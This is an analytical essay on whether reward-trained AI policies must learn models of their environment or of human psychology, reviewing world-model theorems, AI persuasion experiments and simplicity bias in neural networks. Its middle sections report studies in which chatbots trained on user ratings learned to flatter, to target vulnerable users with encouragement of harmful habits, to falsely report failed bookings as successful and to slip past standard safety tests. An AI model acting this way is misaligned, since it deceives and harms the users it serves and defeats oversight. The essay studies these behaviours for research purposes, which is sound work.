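Suppose a dial is equally likely to rest at any of four positions, which is two bits of uncertainty, and a machine chooses how many steps to turn it. Without information about the position, the machine can't reduce the uncertainty. If it learns which half of the dial the pointer is in, it can remove one bit. To bring the dial to zero every time, it needs both bits. If the machine also has a reset button that returns the dial to zero from any position, ΔH(blind) rises to two bits, and the bound no longer requires the machine to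 have any information about the position. A universal trick is like the reset button because it works without information about the person it is used on.

Even where the bound requires information, it doesn't require a model, since the machine could pass two bits straight from a sensor to a motor. Information also doesn't guarantee control. The machine could measure the exact position and still turn the dial the wrong way.

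### Goals that take many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement of a small memory and instead assume that a policy can achieve many long goals. Their environment has a finite number of states. For a single customer, these might be "silent", "asking questions", "annoyed" and "signed up", and the actions would be messages. Each transition probability P is the chance that an action a leads from a state s to a next state s′. They define a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities with a limited error. They also assume that the policy always sees the current state, that the probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

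The policy receives a goal along with the history so far. A goal can be a chain of sub-goals, such as getting the customer to reply, then to ask a question, then to sign up. It can also be a choice between several chains. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest chain. For a failure rate δ, the policy's chance of success on every goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time, this one must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time.

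Theorem 1 shows that the choices of any such deterministic policy, one that never randomises, fix an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof extracts the estimate without looking inside the network, by giving the policy either-or goals. Suppose a reminder gets a silent customer to reply with probability 0.3, and the policy sends 100 reminders, each when the customer is silent. It can succeed by starting with one action and then getting at most k replies, or by starting with another and then getting more than k. A competent policy expects about 30 replies, so it chooses "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. The choice switches when k is near 30, and dividing that value by 100 gives an estimate close to 0.3.

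For a transition with P = 0.5 and a policy with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. A long enough goal can make up for a poor success rate. A policy that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) has the same error bound at depth 451 as the δ = 0.1 policy has at depth 51. The bound is less informative for rare reactions. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.021, twice the probability, so the policy need not have learned whether the reaction ever happens.

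Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained policies on records of random behaviour, and policies trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every policy failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them. Still, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which the policy's average shortfall stayed within 4 per cent. Good average performance may therefore be enough for the method to work in practice, at least in small artificial worlds.

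The result does not hold for a policy whose goals concern only the next state. Theorem 2 shows that even if such a policy is optimal, its choices do not bound any single transition probability. At most, they reveal how the actions rank. If the policy picks the deadline message for a customer, that message must work at least as well as the helpline one, but the acceptance rates could be 12 and 8 per cent or 90 and 80 per cent.

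The company's policy is in this position because it sends one message, receives a yes or a no, and stops, so Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect it to contain a model. It might still learn one, since a shared psychology may be the shortest way to store the rankings for thousands of kinds of people, but that argument depends entirely on a preference for short solutions. A chatbot that must calm an angry customer, find out what went wrong and agree on a refund is closer to the conditions of Theorem 1 if training rewards the outcome of the conversation. If training instead rewards each reply for the immediate reaction, the length of the conversation makes little difference.

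### Random choices, hidden facts and average performance

Richens and colleagues assumed a policy that never randomises and sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Its result covers a policy that randomises only if the failure rate is below one half, because a policy that tosses a coin on every either-or goal already achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and nothing can be learned from its choices. The estimate is also less accurate for policies that randomise. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 at depth 101, the error bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a policy that never randomises. For policies that never randomise, Cifuentes found that competence at choices between two chains of sub-goals is enough, and the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

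The theorem for randomised policies holds even when the policy can't tell any of the environment's states apart. Only the first choice of the policy in the proof depends on the transition probability. After that, the policy can act at random until it has reached the right state and taken the right action as many times as the goal requires. Cifuentes pointed out that this relies on unlimited time, and that a penalty for delay might make the result false. Customers lose patience, so a sales policy is always penalised for delay.

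The proof also defines goals in terms of the environment's true states, so a policy can achieve a goal without receiving any sign of it. Cifuentes noted that if goals refer only to what the policy observes, an optimal policy need not know the environment's hidden states. The company's reward depends only on an observation, whether a customer clicked "accept", and not on whether she was convinced or only wanted the messages to stop. A policy can be optimal for clicks without distinguishing these two cases, unless the difference affects later clicks.

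Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, developed theorems for policies that see only part of their environment and need to do well only on average. The tasks are yes-or-no bets on the future, such as whether a customer will reply by Friday if the company sends reminders on Monday and Thursday. Suppose the true chance of a reply is 0.8. The best possible policy always bets yes and wins with probability 0.8. A policy that makes the wrong bet with probability w wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, which is lower by a fraction of 0.75w. Nayebi calls this fraction the normalised regret. If it is no more than 0.03, the policy bets wrongly at most 4 per cent of the time.

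The same reasoning limits what the policy can forget. Suppose two customers both ended with "I'll think about it", but one had earlier described being cheated and the other had said she was travelling. If the chance of a reply is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, the right bets are opposite. A policy whose memory treats the two histories as identical must bet the same way on both, so its average regret on them is at least 0.375. If such pairs made up a tenth of all cases, they would add at least 0.0375 to the policy's overall average regret. A policy with lower regret than that must distinguish at least some of these customers in memory. Nayebi describes this as belief-like memory, because the policy has to retain whatever past information changes its predictions about the future.

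Nayebi had to exclude evaluations in which one answer is almost always right, because a policy can achieve low regret on them by always giving that answer, without remembering anything. The company's ordinary acceptance rate creates this problem. If one customer in twenty accepts, betting on refusal is right for nearly everyone, and fair bets can't separate a customer who accepts 5 per cent of the time from one who accepts 10 per cent. Nayebi solves this by having the policy choose between betting on the event and entering a series of lotteries with known odds. If a lottery has a 7 per cent chance of winning, the policy should prefer it to a bet that the first customer will accept, but should prefer a bet that the second will accept to the lottery. To make both choices correctly, the policy has to distinguish between the two customers.

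### From small artificial worlds to people

A person's state changes between the first reminder she receives and the tenth. Her reactions have fixed probabilities, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires, only if the state includes her mood and everything she remembers. Most of such a state is hidden, and it almost never recurs, but the either-or goals require the policy to return to the same state and repeat the same action dozens of times. The theorem also assumes that the policy can get from any state to any other, which is false if a customer blocks the company and no message can bring her back. Nayebi's results handle change better because they cover hidden conditions that shift over time. If a change in a customer's circumstances reverses a bet that the evaluation tests, a policy with low regret has to keep track of that change.

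The company can't send the retired nurse the same first message fifty times, but it could group customers and send the message once to each of fifty people with similar records. Each transition probability would then be the share of people with a given record who accept a given message. A model made of these probabilities could serve many goals involving the kinds of people it covers but, unlike a general psychology, wouldn't predict how any other kind of person would respond.

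Theorems about changed environments are more relevant to unfamiliar cases. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who proved that any policy that keeps its regret low across a family of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates the data. An intervention is a deliberate change to that process. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to problems with sequential decisions. For the company, an intervention might be a wave of frauds that makes every customer warier, or a new law that lets customers cancel within two weeks. A policy that kept choosing well after many such changes would need information about what causes people to accept.

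Richens and colleagues showed that succeeding in changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose customers' trust and calm tend to rise together. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they don't determine whether trust causes calm or calm causes trust. The direction of causation matters to a policy only if something outside its experience alters one of them.

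The result by Richens and Everitt, though, assumes that the policy already succeeds across the changes, which is the point in dispute in the compression argument. A patchwork trained on familiar customers may fail as soon as unfamiliar ones arrive, and the theorem does not apply to policies that fail.

The proof by Richens and colleagues requires competence at only about n either-or goals for each transition, but these are also strange goals for a sales system. A company trains its policy to win acceptance every time, not to get at most 30 replies from 100 reminders on one day and more than 30 on the next. Different offers can supply the variety that Wentworth's theorem requires, because they change which message is best, but they don't give the policy a reason to bring the customer into many different states. A general-purpose chatbot fits the proof better, since one user may want help to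 calm a friend, another to negotiate with a landlord and a third to tease a brother without upsetting him.

Richens and colleagues used simple navigation tasks for a single agent as the goals in their proof. They suggested that such tasks could explain how abilities such as planning and social understanding evolved, without any special role for social complexity. On that view, a rich set of goals could force a policy to learn about its environment even if the environment contained only one person rather than many different people.

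### Information in behaviour and structure in the network

Suppose engineers apply the either-or method to a policy in a world of 20 states and 5 actions and recover accurate transition probabilities. They might conclude that the network contains a compact model of its world. That conclusion combines three claims, which the theorems support to different degrees.

The first claim is that the policy's behaviour determines a model, so someone who observes enough of its choices can work out how the environment responds. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues establishes this under its conditions, and Cifuentes extends it to randomised policies and hidden states. Nayebi establishes it for policies that do well on average, although in partly hidden environments the recovered model consists of predictions about the tested events. A lookup table would also satisfy the claim. This world has 20 × 5 ×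 20 = 2,000 transitions, and 50 either-or goals for each would require 100,000 first choices. A policy could store each choice as a single bit in a table, and the engineers would recover the same probabilities from it as from a network that plans ahead.

The second claim is that the network represents the model, meaning that some part of its internal state carries the information and its choices depend on that part. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show how, or whether, a policy uses the model that its choices encode. Wentworth's theorem and Nayebi's result on memory go further, because they apply to what the policy remembers. If two customers require different treatment later, the policy's memories of them must differ. But the differences could be scattered across thousands of numbers in the network, and neither theorem requires the policy to compute them with a shared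 account of people. Touchette and Lloyd's bound gives only a minimum amount of information, and Virgo and colleagues' theorem can attribute a model to a system with no changing internal state.

A network might also learn a good model but plan badly with it, as Richens and colleagues point out, so that its choices reveal little about the model. Researchers who study the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, might then find a model that the either-or method misses.

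The compression argument depends on the third claim, that the representation is compact, but none of these theorems proves it. Wentworth assumes that the policy stores as little as possible. Nayebi makes a similar assumption to show that two successful policies must have matching memories, apart from the labels they use for each state. Both assumptions concern the contents of memory, and neither limits the number of bits in the weights that produce them.

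The table of 100,000 choices shows how the theorems and the compression argument could fit together. For each transition, the right choice switches only once as k rises, so storing the switching point is enough to recover all 50 answers. Each switching point takes 6 bits, or 12,000 bits for all 2,000 transitions. It is also an estimate of a transition probability, so shortening the table this way produces the world model. But the long table earns the same reward, and no theorem here implies that training would shorten it.

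## Tricks that work on nearly everyone

The first premise of the compression argument is that the best action varies across people and situations. For differences between people, the amount of reward at stake is

value of tailoring = average reward with the best message for each person − average reward with the single best message for all

In the newspaper example, the deadline message works better on trusting customers and the helpline message works better on wary ones. If half the customers are wary, sending everyone the same message earns 7 per cent whichever message the company picks, and matching messages to customers earns 9 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. If only one customer in twenty is wary, the gain from matching is 0.2 points. There is no gain for vaccinations, where one message suits both trusting and wary people.

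Most people enjoy praise, hate to miss a bargain and struggle to argue with someone who has more facts. A tactic that exploits one of these shared weaknesses earns reward in almost every conversation. Gaining one point from everybody raises the average reward as much as gaining 50 points from only 2 per cent of people. Training on a large and varied public might therefore teach the system a trick that works on nearly everyone.

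### Facts and personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much tailoring adds to persuasion. The researchers had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. When the models were told only to be as persuasive as they could, opinion moved 8.34 points more than in a control group.

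The researchers supplied personal information in three ways. They put the participant's first rating, and the reasons the participant had written for it, into the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations that came with these facts and nine others, such as age, gender and party. They also trained a reward model to use all of this information when it chose between possible replies. On average, personal information added 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any study. Other changes mattered more:

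| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (estimate) | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

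The reward model is the closest of these to the company's message policy, because it selected replies by how people react. It learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. In the open models, this added 1.15 checkable factual claims per conversation. Across the strategies the researchers tested, each extra claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. Instructions based on psychological theories often did worse. Moral reframing, or arguing from the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the basic instruction.

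The 0.43-point difference probably understates the value of tailoring. Models without personal information could still use everything the participant typed and answer each objection, so the comparison measures only what personal facts add to an ordinary conversation. The models may also have been given the wrong facts or used them poorly. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Replies to individual objections could explain part of that difference, but the model can also present more facts in a longer exchange.

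*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political opinions, the researchers told every model to rely on information. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. The advantage vanished when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, though the debaters it now faced had also practised with the AI that had beaten them. The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

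The researchers also divided the participants by 14 characteristics into 49 overlapping subgroups, and the AI had a statistically significant advantage over humans in 45 of them. The advantage was smaller among people who already agreed with the statement and among those who knew more about the issue, but no other characteristic clearly changed it. We would expect this if a single tactic worked on nearly everyone, but the AI could also have used different arguments in each subgroup.

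A single strategy also worked for donations. The researchers told a model to give everyone concrete facts about what a gift to Save the Children achieves. Participants who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group.

Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little, people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular person. Suppose, as an invented example, that each claim has a one in twenty chance of persuading a given person. Twelve claims would then persuade 46 per cent of people, and 37 claims would persuade 85 per cent. On this account, people differ, but a policy that can send enough arguments doesn't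 need to model how they differ. A model of the person would be more useful to a policy that can send only one short message.

Argyle (2025) used GPT-4 to argue about immigration and school education. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), nearly 3,700 American adults took part. Neither customised messages nor an interactive chat had much more effect than a single generic message.

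### When knowing the person helps

Other researchers have found larger benefits. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, the common theme of research on personalised persuasion by AI is that individual messages work better than generic ones. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites four experiments from 2024 with 1,788 participants, in which messages personalised by ChatGPT were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones, on topics including exercise, the environment and charity. Outside AI, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies in which personalised print materials did better at changing health behaviour.

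*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) describes short debates with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had facts such as the participant's age and politics, the odds that the participant would agree with it more afterwards were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human opponent. Because this figure compares GPT-4 with a human, it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, put the odds for GPT-4 at 1.817 times the human level with personal facts and 1.213 times without them, which suggests that the facts multiplied GPT-4's odds by about 1.5. But the interval for GPT-4 without the facts runs from 17 per cent below the human level to 77 per cent above it, so the true multiplier could be much smaller or larger.

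A study of personalised persuasion can mislead if it has no untailored comparison group. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) describe a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues. In three of them, every chatbot had the participant's political preferences, and personalisation came out as the most effective strategy in an analysis afterwards. The fourth experiment added a group whose chatbots didn't personalise, and there was no significant difference. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

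Physiological signals might reveal more about a person than a list of personal facts does. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size. During the part of the experiment when participants didn't know this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

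The difference may have little to do with reading individuals. The chatbot with the signals was also instructed to infer the person's state and choose a tone. It asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68 per cent of its replies, compared with 92 per cent without the signals. Being more assertive with everyone might have worked just as well. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would help separate these explanations.

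Tailoring can also backfire. In the two donation experiments of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), correctly personalised appeals did better than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals personalised for the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both. If a correct guess about a person gains one point over a generic appeal and a wrong guess loses two, tailoring raises the average score only when more than two guesses in three are right. A policy with a crude model of psychology would score higher by treating everyone alike until its guesses improved.

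The tailored health materials were fixed texts, and the large British study used long conversations. This fits the idea that knowing the person matters most when a message has room for only a few arguments. But Argyle's generic political messages worked about as well as customised ones, which is a counterexample.

### Praise and agreement

Sycophancy, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them, is an obvious candidate for a universal trick. Praise can be the same for everyone. Agreement has to vary because users hold different opinions, but a policy can produce all of that variation with a single rule, which is to find the opinion in the message and endorse it. The rule is no more complex for a million opinions than for two. A policy that follows it can look as if it knows its users, but the rule contains no prediction of how different people react, so variety of opinion alone does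 not raise the effective number of kinds of people.

Training a chatbot on user approval can strengthen its tendency to agree with users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn high ratings from simulated users. Some of these users asked political questions from socialist, liberal, conservative or alt-right positions. The chatbot answering them already tended to agree before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

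The experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that praise is less useful for changing minds. They asked 407 people to decide on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. Experts recommended the budget, and then an assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued against it, using the same prepared arguments for everyone. One version praised the participant's questions and added emojis. Another explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The plain assistant, which did neither, was the most persuasive. Combining praise and analogies was more persuasive than using either alone. With every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

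A friendly tone was not a universal trick in this experiment, but a plain set of counterarguments came close to being one. The assistant didn't know what participants had decided, so the experiment did not test the effect of agreeing with them. It also measured changes of mind, and a user might well give a thumbs-up to a compliment without being persuaded of anything.

### Two users in a hundred

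The main evidence against universal tricks comes from another part of the work by Williams and colleagues. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot whose earlier training had made it almost entirely harmless in these settings. For most tasks, a second copy of the same model played the users. Training went in rounds:

1. The chatbot held short conversations, of one or two turns, with many simulated users. Each conversation had a different starting point.
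2. The model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They adjusted the weights to make the approved replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message.
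5. The new version of the chatbot began the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

At first, all the simulated users could be led to reward harmful behaviour. Within a few rounds, a therapy chatbot encouraged users to take drugs or steal. A booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and an advice chatbot left out the dangers of gambling or smoking. Similar behaviour emerged when the researchers trained Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

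The researchers then made most of the therapist chatbot's users resistant. The profiles of the remaining "gameable" users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users gave high ratings when it encouraged a harmful habit. The resistant users' profiles implied independence, and these users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. When the researchers showed it two profiles that differed only in these traits, it encouraged the gameable user's habit and gave the other user appropriate advice.

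No single reply could win over both groups, so this experiment rewarded telling them apart by design. The reward for doing so may have been small. Suppose the 2 per cent of users who are gameable rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while the others rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. Giving everyone sound advice would average 7.92, and encouraging only the gameable users would raise the average to just 8.02. Selecting extreme conversations could have magnified this difference. In a mixed batch of 160 conversations, about three would involve gameable users. If those three received the highest ratings, they would make up 30 per cent of the ten approved examples. The average reward alone can therefore understate how strongly a training method responds to a rare kind of person.

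Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the manipulation. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, in one case making them three quarters of it, but the harmful behaviour hardly decreased. They also had GPT-4o-mini find and remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, although none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. With this filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

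Standard tests did little to detect the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxic language often barely changed after training, and a chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples could improve the scores without removing the manipulation.

### A psychology or one learned cue

Two simple rules could have produced the therapist chatbot's targeting. Williams and colleagues ran further experiments, in which half the users were gameable, to test how much the choice of cue mattered.

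In one experiment, Williams and colleagues removed the traits and made favourite colour the only difference between users. Gameable users had possessions such as a lucky red armband, and the others had things like a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and learned it faster than when the cue was gullibility. The researchers suggested that the word "gullible" might make the model more careful and so slow its discovery of harmful replies. Liking red has no psychological connection to wanting bad advice, so the chatbot must have learned to link the two from the ratings.

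In other versions, the chatbot had to infer more. When users' messages gave only faint hints, it struggled to tell gameable users from others in one turn but did so easily in two. When both groups started with identical messages, it could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others. So it had learned to pick up signs during a conversation, which takes more than looking up a word in a profile. But it still had to sort people into only two groups, and it could do that by detecting signs that someone will welcome encouragement, without predicting anything else about them.

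The harmful behaviour also spread to new topics. A chatbot that had learned to nudge users towards risky actions began to lie about bookings, although its training had not included bookings. A general tendency to say whatever pleases the user would explain this better than a separate rule for each topic, and such a tendency doesn't require a model of how users differ.

The model's written reasoning is also ambiguous evidence. When Williams and colleagues let the chatbot reason in a private scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often proposed manipulating users for the users' own good. That could reflect beliefs about the people it was talking to. But such reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces a reply, and the researchers thought training had distorted it to justify whatever had earned high ratings. Research on how models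 represent users internally gives more direct evidence.

All the gameable users in the experiment were simulated. Williams and colleagues judged that repeated training on real users would be expensive and perhaps unethical. They decided what the simulated users would reward, so the results show that training can find and exploit differences between users, but not how common such differences are among real people. For most tasks, the simulated users were also copies of the model being trained, which may have made their reactions unusually easy for it to predict.

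They did point to a study with real people, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators, the people who evaluate their answers, about factual and coding questions. But a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so, as Williams and colleagues noted, it can learn only tactics that work on average. Wen's results are evidence that training on human reactions produces manipulation, but they don't show that the manipulation varies from person to person. The chatbot of Han and colleagues also learned from real users' feedback, and the goodbyes that earned it hearts spread to conversations in which the user wanted to continue.

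### When a trick wears out

Defenders of the compression argument can reply that universal tricks don't last. If every company writes "offer ends tonight", customers learn to ignore it, and the policy has to find something else. But if everyone learns at the same rate, the policy can switch to another universal trick. Tailoring becomes more valuable only if people learn at different rates, so that the deadline still works on one customer but not on another who has seen it fifty times. Even then, the policy might only need to count how often each customer has seen each trick, without modeling their psychology more broadly.

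Evidence that people adapt is thin. After Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors, the advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. But they always did this halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity could explain the fall, and they found no clear evidence that the effect on opinions had weakened. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites an experiment in which personalised messages kept their advantage even when people knew they were personalised. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in the 2026 study that labelling messages as AI-written has not been found to make them less persuasive. Their own participants seemed largely unable to tell which factual claims were false, so a policy could keep adding claims even if many were inaccurate.

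Five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. People may have forgotten the arguments rather than become resistant to them, and might respond just as strongly to a new conversation. Most experiments in the 2025 meta-analysis tested one-off situations, such as rating a single message, so they can't show what happens when someone encounters the same tactic every week.

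The compression argument may be stronger once a universal trick has little more to add. In the 2026 study, persuasion rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of factual claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the 0.43 points from personal information in the earlier study equal the gain from four or five extra claims for a chatbot that already makes 37, or about 24 extra claims for one that makes 200. This comparison is rough because it combines two studies and assumes that the claims caused the whole difference, but it shows how tailoring could become the easier way to improve as each extra claim adds less.

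A reader may stop paying attention long before the 200th claim. An experiment could give chatbots a fixed word limit, and personal information in only half the conversations, to test whether tailoring matters more when space is short. If it does, the company's one-message policy would benefit more from learning about its customers than a chatbot that has fifteen minutes to talk.

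## Whether gradient descent finds the short solution

The compression argument holds only if gradient descent tends toward short solutions and can reach them. Researchers have mostly tested this on tasks that don't involve people, such as sums, board games and planetary orbits, because they know what a short solution to those tasks looks like and can check whether a network found it.

### What counts as short

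Description length depends on the language used to describe the policy. A model of psychology is shorter in a language with a built-in command for "estimate distrust" than in one with only addition and comparison. Switching languages changes any length by at most the size of a translator between them, but a translator could take a million bits, enough to change whether the model of psychology or the patchwork is shorter. For gradient descent, the relevant language is the network, where "simple" can mean several things.

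"Simple" could mean smooth, so that a small change in a customer's record changes the message only slightly. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. A rule can be short as a program without being smooth. For example, "Send the discount if the number of past refusals is even" takes only a few bits, but its answer flips with every new refusal.

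"Short" could also mean having few weights, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how networks behave. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the training data. Engineers do often push networks toward small weights, though, by adding weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

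Finally, a simple policy might be one that needs little computation, and a human simulator needs a lot. Suppose that simulating the retired nurse as she reads a message means running one 50,000-bit routine 200 times, once for each step in her thinking. A program can store the routine once and loop. In a typical language model, each layer has its own weights and information passes through each layer once, so the network needs a separate copy of the routine for every step, or ten million bits in all. If each step takes two layers, the simulation also needs 400 layers, whereas Llama-3-8B has 32, enough for 16 steps. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning can use its layers again for every word, so it can simulate more steps. A policy that picks a message in a single pass can't do this, but it could easily compute a formula that adds up a few estimated traits.

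### Random networks and simple functions

The classic evidence for a simplicity bias came from untrained networks. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) repeatedly gave a small network random weights and recorded which function it computed. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. If all were equally likely, even ten billion samples would almost certainly contain no repeats. But some functions came up repeatedly. A function's probability was roughly inversely proportional to its rank by frequency, which implies that the most common function appears about once in 89 samples and that the probabilities span some 39 orders of magnitude.

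The common functions were ones that a compression program could shorten a lot. This fits a bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is its approximate description length in bits, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of description length lower the ceiling on P(f) by a factor of about 1,000. Other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar but not identical rankings.

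If simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights, gradient descent should find them more often. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested how much this matters by weakening the bias toward simple functions. They used a deeper network on the same kind of task and increased the spread of its initial weights, which makes complex functions more likely. They trained it on 64 of the 128 inputs until it answered all of them correctly, then tested it on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training answers, so a learner with no preference among them does no better than guessing. The network with the usual spread did well when the target function was simple. With the widest spread, it did much worse, although the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one.

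Such a large preference can still be too weak, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the preference has to halve with each bit to cancel this growth. Mingard and colleagues saw similar effects with handwritten digits and small photographs. The functions that gradient descent found were about as complex as expected from randomly sampling weights, which suggests that most of the bias comes from the network's design rather than the training method.

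These results support part of the compression argument. But the functions were at most 128 bits long, and every network did badly on very complex targets. If human psychology takes a million bits to describe, the same bias may favour a simpler and less accurate model.

The bias also applies only to which answers a network gives, not to how it computes them. If a patchwork and a general psychology would each send the same message as the other to every possible customer, they are the same function, so they have the same K and the bias can't favor either one. A policy might therefore respond to new people as a simple rule would, without having a compact internal mechanism.

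### When the simplest cue wins

A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to ignore better information. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is an easy cue that fails only for polar bears, while shape works almost every time but is harder to compute. (The lead author is Harshay Shah, not the Rohin Shah who discussed human models with Garrabrant.)

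The researchers built artificial datasets in which they controlled how complex each cue was. The simplest cue needed one threshold, with "yes" above it and "no" below. A more complex cue alternated between "yes" and "no" across seven bands, which takes six thresholds. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the examples so that it no longer predicted the answer. Shuffling the simplest cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others made no difference, even when there were 249 complex cues and only one simple one.

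In another dataset, every image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart 95.4 per cent of the time when it had to rely on the photographs.

The networks even preferred a simple cue that was less reliable. In one experiment, the simple cue could give the right answer at most 95 per cent of the time, while each seven-band cue was always right. The networks learned to use the seven-band cues perfectly when the simple cue was absent, but when it was present they ignored them and got about 95 per cent of new examples right. They scored 98 per cent or more on the training examples, presumably because they had memorised many of the exceptions. In the company example, this would be like learning a universal trick and a list of exceptions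 that didn't help with new customers.

This solution fails the minimum description length criterion. Correcting a 5 per cent error rate takes about 0.29 bits per example, or 2,900 bits for 10,000 examples, while six thresholds at 20 bits each take only 120 bits. Gradient descent found the rule that was simpler in itself but needs far more bits once the errors are included.

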